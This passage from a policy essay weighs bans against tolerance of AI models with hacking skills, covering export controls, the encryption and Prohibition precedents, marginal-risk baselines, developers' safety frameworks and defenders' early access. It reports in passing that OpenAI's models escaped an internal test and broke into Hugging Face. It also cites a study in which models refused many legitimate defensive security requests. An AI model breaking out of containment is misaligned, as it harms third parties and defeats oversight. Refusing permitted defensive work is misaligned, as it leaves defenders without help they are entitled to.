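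Developers' choices are also less independent of the state than this reply suggests. In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) argues that the threat of export controls has made American developers restrict their models more heavily. Fable had returned two weeks earlier with a filter that, according to Anthropic, refused more harmless requests than before. Nobody has shown that this filter blocked Hugging Face, but a developer that has just lost a product for 18 days has good reason to make its filters too strict.

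A ban could also exempt defenders. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved security teams fuller use of its models. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the attack, objects in an article for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, that a team in an emergency needs to fall back on a model it has already tested, not on a process for granting exceptions. A company could apply before it needs help, but a school or a small hospital may not think to.

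It is harder to say how often guardrails hinder defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending live computer systems in an American college competition. The paper counted evasive or uselessly general answers as refusals, and by that measure the models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system (close off its weak points). Saying that they had permission did not help the students, as the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that did not.

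Those models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for current ones. They refused no requests to analyse logs, the task that Hugging Face could not get help with in 2026. Better guardrails are possible in principle. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests weighing how much an answer would contribute to an attack against how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests. Regulators could write similar criteria into an exemption.

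Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that many other companies signed, argues against prohibition because defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. Many of the signatories sell or build on open models. The argument assumes that attackers would keep their models despite a ban. If a ban kept the models from most attackers, defenders would have fewer attacks to repel, although they would still want the models to find flaws before attackers do.

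### Powers that have to keep growing

Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, worry more about what enforcement does to government. They describe three features of an "extraordinary" intervention. It restricts an activity because of harm that officials expect but that has not yet occurred. It burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking through an emergency declaration, an executive order or a similar unilateral act. Not every such intervention has all three features, but the more it has, the stronger the justification they demand.

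The June directive was precautionary, burdened innocent people, and bypassed the legislature. The clause that New York dropped from its RAISE Act would have shared the first two features, but the legislature had passed it. Many ordinary safety laws also share those two. A country that licenses explosives, for example, acts before anyone gets hurt and burdens quarry owners who have done nothing wrong. These features are a reason to examine a ban's benefits closely, but they do not make it unusual. Bypassing the legislature is more unusual, and supporters of a ban can avoid it by getting a statute passed.

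Kapoor and Narayanan also claim that a government trying to stop a capability from spreading will need more and more power. Each restriction leaves a gap that calls for another restriction. Controls on chips do not cover open weights, and limits on open weights do not cover closed models. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of nonproliferation where they would stop, and whether they would also limit the movement of researchers between countries. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but governments did not have to rebuild the system every few years. New software technologies with dangerous uses will keep appearing, and each could bring new demands for control.

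This argument is convincing for a ban on a fixed capability but less so for a rule that covers only the frontier, where there are few companies to watch. Governments also sometimes withdraw or narrow their restrictions. The Trump administration lifted its June directive after 18 days and by August had exempted open-weight models from its reviews. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves regard export controls on chips as a modest intervention and think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

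Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, raised an early version of the worry about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a white paper that proposed safety standards and licences for frontier models. He reasoned that someone can always use a general-purpose model to do harm, so the only way to rule out misuse is to limit the public to a narrow service built on it. People inside the company would still have the whole model and could adapt it, study its workings and use it to build a better one. Their lead would grow until they were more powerful than any state. Others would try to steal the weights, or to get jobs at the companies and agencies that controlled them.

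Some of this has happened without a licensing law. In June 2026 a few trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, while everyone else got the more heavily guarded Fable. But the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the closed frontier in general ability, so the gap is far smaller than Howard feared. A ban on publishing strong models would probably widen the gap. The power this gave the leading companies would depend on whether they also had to offer their models widely and on fair terms.

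Howard's alternative was to regulate how people use models and leave development alone. He argued that a model can do no harm until someone uses it. But a rule about what customers may do would not have applied to OpenAI's escaped models, which broke into another company during an internal test, before OpenAI had released the prototype to anyone.

### The export controls on encryption

Many opponents of AI bans cite the American attempt to control encryption in the 1990s. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it, to keep foreign adversaries from communicating in secret. Companies could sell strong products at home, but the mass-market versions they sold abroad generally had to use keys of only 40 bits, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, took eight days to find one by trying possible values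 on borrowed computers.

People evaded the controls in several ways. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free encryption program called PGP, which spread abroad over the internet in 1991. The government investigated him for three years and brought no charges. The controls did not cover printed books, so supporters published PGP's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages of it back into a computer. Foreign companies wrote their own encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Lance Hoffman and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 of them from 35 countries.

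American companies complained that they were losing sales, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the licensing of encryption source code violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The court agreed to rehear the case, but the Commerce Department dropped most of the controls in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Kapoor and Narayanan credit this combination of court rulings and executive action with making secure online banking and shopping possible.

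The controls also weakened American defences. To sell abroad, companies had built a weak encryption option into browsers and web servers, and much of that code remained in use after the government relaxed the controls in 2000. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could force a connection to use the weak, export-grade keys, an attack they named FREAK. More than a third of the websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable.

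Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls failed. The controls did fail to keep strong encryption from anyone determined to have it, but ordinary users abroad made do with weak products for most of the decade, which must have been useful to American intelligence.

AI models differ from encryption in two ways that favour a ban. One person could write PGP, and protesters printed a working encryption algorithm on a T-shirt, whereas only a few companies can train a frontier model. Encryption also protects its user and harms others only indirectly, while a hacking model can attack thousands of strangers, so a government has more to gain by restricting the model. The history of encryption is good evidence that controls fail to stop software from spreading once it is public, and that they can leave defenders with worse tools, but it does not show that a government would fail to stop a dozen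 known companies from publishing a model in the first place. It also counts against the idea that government powers of this kind only ever grow, since courts and businesses forced the controls on encryption to be loosened.

### Models held back and then released

The Economist, in a 2026 leader republished by Mint, argues that societies adapt to AI best when it improves gradually. It warns that if regulators held back several generations of models as strong as Mythos, the few people with access would acquire great power, and everyone else would face a huge leap in AI ability when the models came out.

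Whether a delay has this effect depends on its form. Suppose developers produce a better model every three months. If regulators hold each one for six months, every model reaches the public late, but a new one still arrives every three months and each step is as small as before. If regulators hold back everything for two years and then give in, eight generations arrive together. The Economist's objection applies to the second policy. Its editorial favours evaluating models and then releasing them to trusted institutions before everyone else, which is a version of the first policy.

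A ban can also end against regulators' wishes. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a single technical advance could make models much cheaper to train, so that a banned capability spreads all at once. They add that the damage would be greater if governments had relied on the ban and neglected other defences. This is plausible, but the extra damage would come more from the neglect than from the ban itself.

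AI capabilities also jump when nobody has held anything back, as they did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest simulated network. A short delay would reduce the impact of such a jump if defenders could use the new model first.

### Alcohol prohibition

During Prohibition, from January 1920 to December 1933, the United States banned the production, transport and sale of alcoholic drinks. People could still drink what they already had, and the law exempted wine for religious services and whisky on prescription. The evidence on whether Prohibition did more harm than good is mixed, even though it is the standard example of a ban that did.

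Prohibition did reduce drinking, even though many people broke the law. Illegal sales went unrecorded, so Miron and Zwiebel (1991), in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, estimated consumption from arrests for drunkenness, deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, and cases of alcoholic psychosis. They found that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose within several years to between 60% and 70%. Dills and Miron (2004), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, estimated that Prohibition cut deaths from cirrhosis by 10 to 20%.

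Prohibition's effect on violence is disputed. The official homicide rate rose from just under 7 per 100,000 people in 1920 to almost 10 in 1933, and gangs that could not take their disputes to court certainly killed some of the victims. But the early figures left out several states, including violent ones in the South, so the rise looks larger than it was. Owens (2011), in *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?*, compared states that banned alcohol at different times and found that murder rates did not increase when a ban began. Owens attributed the trend mainly to changes in the population.

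During Prohibition, the US government made manufacturers add methanol and other poisons to industrial alcohol so that nobody would drink it. Bootleggers stole the alcohol and tried to purify it, officials ordered stronger poisons, and people drank it anyway. *The Chemist's War* (Blum, 2010) reports an estimate that the poisoned alcohol killed at least 10,000 people. In 1930 a contaminated medicine called Jamaica ginger, which many people bought for its alcohol, paralysed tens of thousands more.

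A ban on AI models would be unlikely to cause gang wars, since a file that anyone can copy for free is hardly worth fighting over. It could, however, have a parallel to Prohibition's poisoned alcohol, because people who can no longer get a model from a reputable site may download one that somebody has altered to steal their data or write insecure code. Reducing the number of users may also prevent less harm with AI than with alcohol. When a third of drinking stops, roughly a third of its harm may stop too, but one skilled group with a banned model could do more damage than everyone who gave it up would have done. Because Prohibition tried to change the habits of millions of people, many of whom could brew at home, it is a fair warning about banning the use of AI models but weak evidence about banning their release.

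### Rules that most people break

In *The War on Alcohol* (2015), the historian Lisa McGirr describes how police enforced Prohibition most harshly against immigrants, Black Americans and the poor, while wealthier people drank with little fear of arrest. Unequal enforcement of a widely broken law can do harm whatever effect the law has on drinking or, in the case of AI, on cyberattacks.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, argues in the *Summa Theologiae* that human law should not forbid every vice, because most of the people it governs are far from perfect. He thinks lawmakers should forbid only the graver vices, which the majority can avoid, and chiefly those that hurt others, such as murder and theft. If lawmakers demand more than people can bear, people come to despise the law and do worse things.

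Aquinas's test supports only some objections to AI bans. Ordinary programmers might constantly break a law against asking a model how to exploit a software flaw, often for good reasons. But the test would allow a law against publishing a model that helps people make biological viruses, because that law would bind a few companies, which can obey it easily, and would aim to prevent mass killing.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller lists eight ways to fail at making law in *The Morality of Law* (1964). One is to let officials act differently from the rules they have announced. People who obey a rule need to know that the government will keep to it too. By this standard the AI Diffusion Rule was bad law from May 2025 until its repeal in November 2026, because it required licences that officials had orders not to demand. Another failure is to keep rules from the people they affect. The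 government never published its June letter to Anthropic, so outsiders know its scope and reasons mostly at second hand, as Tech Policy Press points out. Fuller's complaint applies just as strongly to tacit tolerance, and a legislature can answer it by repealing the rule or enforcing it.

An unenforced ban also lets officials choose whom to punish. In 1940 Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general, warned federal prosecutors that they could find some technical offence that almost anyone had committed, and that the danger lay in picking the person first and then looking for the crime. If a law forbade hosting any model with advanced hacking skills, and 50 companies hosted such models, an official could charge only the company that had criticised the president. That company would have little defence, because it had broken the law. American courts forbid such prosecutions, but the company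 would have to prove that the government had spared similar offenders and had an improper motive.

This worry has a basis in Anthropic's experience. The June directive came not long after a public quarrel between the company and the Pentagon, which raised suspicions of a grudge. The Economist thought those suspicions had eased once the administration appeared to make OpenAI limit a model too. In a separate dispute, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California found one designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, while an appeals court upheld the other. Neither designation banned a capability, but they show officials using broad security powers against a single AI company. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the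 Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restrictions on access to models need scrutiny for the same reason.

### Which harms a better rule would avoid

Some of these harms follow from forbidding something useful, and others from doing it badly.

| Harm | Does every ban cause it? | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Yes, to some degree | Supervised services that offer lawful users a similar ability |
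| Loss of defence | Only if defenders need the capability | Access for defenders, arranged before an attack |
| Growth of state power | Some of it, and more each year if the ban covers a fixed capability | A rule limited to the frontier, with an expiry date and review by courts |
| Sudden jumps | No | A short, fixed delay for each model |
| Damage to law | No | A published rule that few companies have to follow and officials enforce evenly |

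The last two harms depend mostly on how a ban is drafted and administered. The United States might do better with a stricter law than it has now. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that, without a comprehensive federal statute on AI, the government has to use export controls and supply-chain designations for purposes they do not fit. A statute that set a threshold in advance and specified what evidence officials need would leave less room for favouritism.

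A licensing system could also borrow from free-speech law. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly to defend a refusal, and carry the burden of proof. Under a similar rule, the Commerce Department would have had to explain its June letter to a judge.

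Careful drafting does less to stop a ban from weakening defenders. If a ban lets thousands of security teams run a hacking model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did, some copies will leak. Regulators therefore have to accept either weaker defenders or a less effective ban. They hardly face this choice for a capability that few defenders need, such as detailed help with making a biological virus.

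A ban on all Chinese open-weight models, which officials have considered, would be especially harmful. It would cover harmless models along with dangerous ones and take away the kind of fallback that Hugging Face used. It would also raise costs for many small companies. Nearly half of the founders who responded to a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator said that open-weight models powered their products, according to an Atlantic Council article whose author works in venture capital. The author suggests that the government could prosecute fraud and trade-secret theft, and decline to buy certain models, without forbidding private companies to run them. The proposed No Adversarial AI Act roughly follows this approach, since it would apply only to federal agencies. Such measures would do much less harm than a general ban, but they would do little to keep a dangerous model from an attacker.

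## The argument that the capability is already available

In the net-benefit formula, H counts only the harm that attackers could not do without the capability. If they can already download a model that writes working attacks, a second one seems to add almost nothing to H, so even a ban with small drawbacks would do more harm than good. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it objected to the suspension of Fable 5 partly because weaker models could find the same flaws. The arithmetic is sound, but people who disagree about what is already available can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

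### What marginal risk measures

Researchers call the disputed quantity marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. For a new model M, it is a difference:

marginal risk = R(B + M) − R(B)

This comparison is between the harm expected from a group of users if a model is released and the harm expected if those users have only the alternatives available without it. The result depends on which alternative tools are counted, which users are included, and the date of the comparison.

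Some invented figures show how much this matters. The table gives the chance that one attempt at a serious cyberattack succeeds.

| Tools the attacker has | Unskilled attacker | Skilled attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Web search and ordinary hacking software | 1% | 20% |
| The same, plus existing open-weight models | 4% | 38% |
| The same, plus whatever help closed models give | 5% | 39% |
| All of these, plus the new model | 6% | 40% |

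Suppose a regulator blocks any model that increases the chance of success of either unskilled or skilled attackers by more than a quarter. Compared with web search, a new model makes unskilled attackers six times as likely to succeed and skilled ones twice as likely, so the regulator blocks it. Compared with existing open-weight models, it increases unskilled attackers' chance of success by 50% and skilled attackers' by only about 5%, so the regulator still blocks it. If the baseline also includes closed models, the increases are 20% for unskilled attackers and about 3% for skilled ones, so the regulator allows it. The added harm may still be large. If unskilled attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, an increase in their success rate from 5% to 6% means ten more successful attacks.

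A closed model counts as already available only to the extent that attackers can get it to help them, and few could have done that with Mythos 5. Availability also depends on hardware. A new model that matched the very large Kimi K3 on tests but ran on a home computer would be no more capable, but it would greatly increase what most people could do.

Some developers compare new models with the tools available at a fixed past date. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model crosses the "High" threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the companies used current tools instead, each new model would have to greatly outdo last year's to cross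 the threshold, and a steadily improving series of models might never do so.

### From a research method to a reason for release

The idea became prominent in February 2024, when Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They proposed six steps for assessing a claim that open models are dangerous: identify the threat, establish the risk without open models, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state the uncertainties. They found that existing research was not good enough to determine the marginal risk. For example, a researcher might show that a model can explain how to obtain a virus, but not check whether a search engine can explain it just as well.

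Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Later evidence supports their concern about images, since Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The judgement about software flaws is out of date, because open-weight models can now find unknown flaws in browsers.

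The US Commerce Department adopted the concept in July 2024, when its telecommunications agency, NTIA, compared open-weight models with closed models and other technologies in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. NTIA wanted the comparison to keep regulators from treating open models more harshly than equally risky alternatives, but warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

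Other writers have since used the comparison to decide which models need scrutiny. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier, standard tests for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. This saves effort, but because the frontier moves, a model that needed the strictest evaluation one year could count as well below the frontier a year or two later, even though it is just as capable of attacking a hospital. The closed models that overtook it may have guardrails that attackers cannot easily remove. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by recommending lower danger thresholds for open-weight models and periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

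In *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier suggests that Congress focus on abilities that were previously impossible or limited to a few well-resourced actors. Existing law, with modest changes, could deal with worse versions of familiar problems. Frazier counts AI-guided pathogen design as a leap because it could give people with little scientific training an ability that only advanced state programmes once had. But attackers' abilities can also grow gradually with each release, in which case regulators may never find a single model that makes the leap.

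### What developers allow themselves

OpenAI explicitly allows itself to reduce the safeguards it requires in a capability area if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information that supports this claim. Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

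Another passage in the framework lets rivals' releases affect OpenAI's decisions even if these conditions aren't met. When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". The group could give that risk considerable weight without OpenAI announcing that it had relaxed anything.

These rules may change. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still using those thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" in hacking.

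Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because it fears that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

Anthropic may now go ahead even if it finds that AI poses a high risk across the industry, partly because its own models add relatively little to that risk. In that case, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor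 will soon match a model of its own that can automate AI research, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. A defender of the change replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions already let Anthropic revise key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. Researchers at the think tank GovAI say in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they would rather a company be honest about such limits than make promises it would not keep, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

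Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that some safeguards protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. This is a reason for developers to coordinate, but it does not by itself permit DeepMind to relax its own safeguards. However, the February 2025 version also warned that DeepMind's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

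Meta's thresholds take into account whether a capability is already available elsewhere. Under its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), if Meta could not reduce the risk from a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, it would stop developing that model. If a rival's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that the threshold did not apply to its own, without needing a separate clause about rivals.

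### What the law allows

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, permits a narrower comparison. A developer can do less evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a reference model. The reference model must generally have passed the code's risk assessment, unless it was on the market before the code came out. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards to compare the two, and it rarely knows this much about a competitor's closed model. OpenAI's clause is almost the reverse, since it applies when a rival's safeguards are inadequate.

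In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for the European and Californian rules, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The framework's procedure for accepting a risk does not mention rivals.

California's SB 53 excludes from "catastrophic risk" any risk from information a model provides if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore claim the exclusion because the information is in a textbook, but not because a rival's chatbot already provides it. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not apply to a model that carries out an attack itself.

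American export controls include an older version of this argument, called foreign availability. The Commerce Department can lift a national security control if a comparable product is available from a non-American source in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. The AI Diffusion Rule went further by automatically exempting some closed models from control. Commerce did not have to show that the most advanced published model was as capable as the exempted models, or that the people Commerce was worried about could run the published model.

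### How small increases add up

A developer can truthfully report that its model adds little risk even while the total risk grows quickly. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5%, the total ends up about 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). A rule that permits any increase of up to 5% would block none of these releases, because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next.

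The risk grows this way only if each model adds to what people can already do. Ten models with identical abilities, available to the same people, may be hardly more dangerous than one. But in that case, developers should be able to show that the added risk is close to zero, not merely small.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) illustrates the moral problem with a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The bandits later have scruples, so each instead takes one bean from every villager. Nobody can notice the harm that any one bandit does, but the villagers still have no lunch. Developers who each add an undetectable amount of risk are in a similar position, and a regulator who judges their releases one at a time will miss the total risk.

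The argument also gives the first developer to publish a capability great influence over everyone else. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous. Suppose ten developers could each publish a model that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Once one developer has published, the other nine can truthfully say that the capability is already available, and blocking them may achieve little, so a regulator needs to concentrate on the first release.

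Developers may also treat a capability that only experts have as if everyone had it. OpenAI's governance framework guards against this by assigning its lowest tier to models that give experts minor help with biological weapons, and the next tier to models that give novices meaningful help. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with resources like a developer's. They add that these groups affect one another, because ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has modified. Novices then have the model, though they may still be unable to run it or act on its advice.

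Even an identical model can add risk by giving attackers a backup. Suppose attackers use a closed service that has a 50% chance of shutting them out within a year, through better guardrails or a government order. If a second, equally capable service has the same chance independently, the probability that attackers still have access to at least one rises from 50% to 75%. The second service gives attackers no new capability on the day of its release, but it makes a mistake harder to correct later. This objection is weaker for open-weight models, since nobody can recall the first one. A second open-weight model could still add risk if download sites and cloud companies had removed the first.

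### Baselines that do not drift

Regulators could prevent this drift by freezing the baseline at a fixed date, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for some thresholds. Ten successive increases of 5% would then be measured as a 63% increase. But testing against old tools is awkward because testers have to exclude current AI, which is now built into search engines. With a frozen baseline, regulators would also eventually treat abilities that everyone has had for years as dangerous. Blocking a model for having such an ability would prevent hardly any harm.

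A regulator could use both baselines. It could compare with a fixed date to see how far attackers' abilities have grown and how much protection society now needs, and with current tools to see what blocking a particular model would achieve.

A cumulative limit would turn the first comparison into a rule. If regulators allowed a total increase of 20% over the 2026 level, and each release added 5% to the level before it, the first three releases would pass but the fourth would fail because it would bring the total increase to about 22%. The rule would favour developers who released first, so regulators might have to reserve part of the allowance for newcomers or for especially useful models.

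Measurement is a harder problem. To distinguish a 40% success rate from a 42% one by the usual statistical standards, testers would need about 9,500 attempts with each model. Automated hacking tests could perhaps include that many attempts, but laboratory trials with people could not. A practical limit would have to rely on larger increases in the success rate or on expert judgement.

Regulators could also require developers to disclose how they compared a model with existing tools. A useful disclosure would name the models in the baseline, the users and the date, and report tests of all the models under the same conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised parts of this, but nobody outside the companies can force them to include an unfavourable comparison. Tse and colleagues write that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. If every result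 were published, attackers would learn which model to download, so a regulator could examine the full comparison and publish a summary.

### Whom the argument excuses

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague offers George a job researching them and points out that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do the work more zealously. The colleague's argument has some force because George cannot stop the research, but it would be a poor excuse for the government that runs the laboratory, which can.

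Regulators can prevent some risks that a single developer cannot. Anthropic defines marginal risk in relation to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to prevent the risks from OpenAI's models, but Congress can make rules for both companies. If regulators accept each company's argument that the others will go ahead anyway, the companies may all release models that none would have released alone. Regulators should therefore exclude from the baseline for marginal risk any model that they could still restrict without unacceptable drawbacks, and compare a rule for all the companies with no rule at all.

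The argument supports tolerance when the regulator cannot restrict the existing capability and the same users can get it at a similar cost and with as few guardrails. For example, an American company could make a good case for publishing a model no better at hacking than GLM-5.3 and no easier to run. The Chinese model's weights are already public, so blocking the American one would do little to stop attackers. The company could not use Astra to justify publishing the first open-weight model with Astra's hacking ability, because attackers would gain a version that lacked OpenAI's guardrails and that nobody could withdraw.

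## Tolerating a capability while preparing for it

If attackers can already download a model that breaks into hospital networks, blocking a second one does little to protect the hospitals, which need their own defences. The fourth premise of the argument for tolerance is that better measures than a ban exist. Some do in 2026, but most are voluntary, and many depend on work that too few people have time to do. No published American rule makes a model's release depend on whether anyone has done that work.

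### Tolerance with duties

British nuclear regulators tolerate a risk only while somebody controls it and keeps reducing it. Nobody can control who runs a published model, so the equivalent duty in AI has to be to protect what attackers would target. Someone has to fix vulnerable software, screen orders for dangerous DNA and stockpile protective equipment. A regulator who leaves a capability legal and arranges none of this avoids the drawbacks of a ban but does not make the harm less likely.

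The aim of such work is resilience, society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks, whatever tools the attackers have. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, prefer resilience to nonproliferation because it spreads defences across society rather than relying on a single chokepoint. It also helps against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics, so the money isn't wasted if the AI threat turns out smaller than expected.

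Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws faster than unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions have been rough. When worms first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. This time, Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk.

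### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the buffer for hacking was six to seven months.

Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer at either end. They can extend the far end by delaying when everyone gets the capability. Toner supports limited delays of this kind and objects only to restrictions meant to last indefinitely. Toner also values the current practice of companies keeping frontier models private, with open equivalents appearing months or years later.

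A good near-term forecast lets preparation start before any model has the capability. Companies run trials that measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon. OpenAI reported that its Deep Research model was close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and Toner considered this forecast clear enough to start preparing at once.

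Capabilities can also arrive sooner than forecast. In June 2026 Anthropic expected models with powerful hacking skills to become widely available within six to twelve months (Aydogan, 2026, *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure*). GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on the Chrome test in August, so a water company that had planned to be ready by December would have been too late for at least one kind of attack.

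### Where preparation can interrupt an attack

Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible measures by where they act in a chain of five steps from an AI capability to damage. Someone develops the capability, it spreads to users (diffusion), somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Bans and guardrails act on the first two steps. Adaptation takes the spread of the capability as given and acts on the other three.

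They compare this with climate policy, where governments can cut emissions or adjust to a warmer world. The OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adjustment.

One of their worked cases is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. The table applies it to a power grid.

| Step | What happens | Type of measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | A small group attacks the grid with AI's help | Avoidance: make the attempt harder or riskier | Agreements to track and prosecute attackers across borders; better detection of intruders |
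| Initial harm | The power goes off | Defence: make the attempt fail | AI tools that find and repair flaws; warnings shared between operators |
| Impact | Patients die and businesses lose money | Remedy: limit the damage | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |

Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and don't assess how well each would work. Several need no AI, such as a hospital generator, which is as useful after a storm as after a cyberattack.

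Untested remedies are easy to overestimate. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes a SANS Institute survey in which every industrial security chief who answered expected their plants to keep running if hackers took over the company's office systems. Of these, 62% were counting on manual controls for a time, and the rest on running isolated equipment indefinitely. Their engineers were less sure, and a drill would show which group is right.

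Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to repeatedly assess risks, choose responses, and then carry them out and measure the results. They warn that carrying out responses can be slow, citing smoking, where societies took decades to act after the danger was widely understood.

### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public while partners used it to search their own software for flaws (Anthropic, 2026).

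Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the project's first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care.

Repairs have gone much more slowly, at least in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic has searched this software itself and publishes a running count (Anthropic, 2026). These were the totals on 2 November.

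| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers fixed | 629 |

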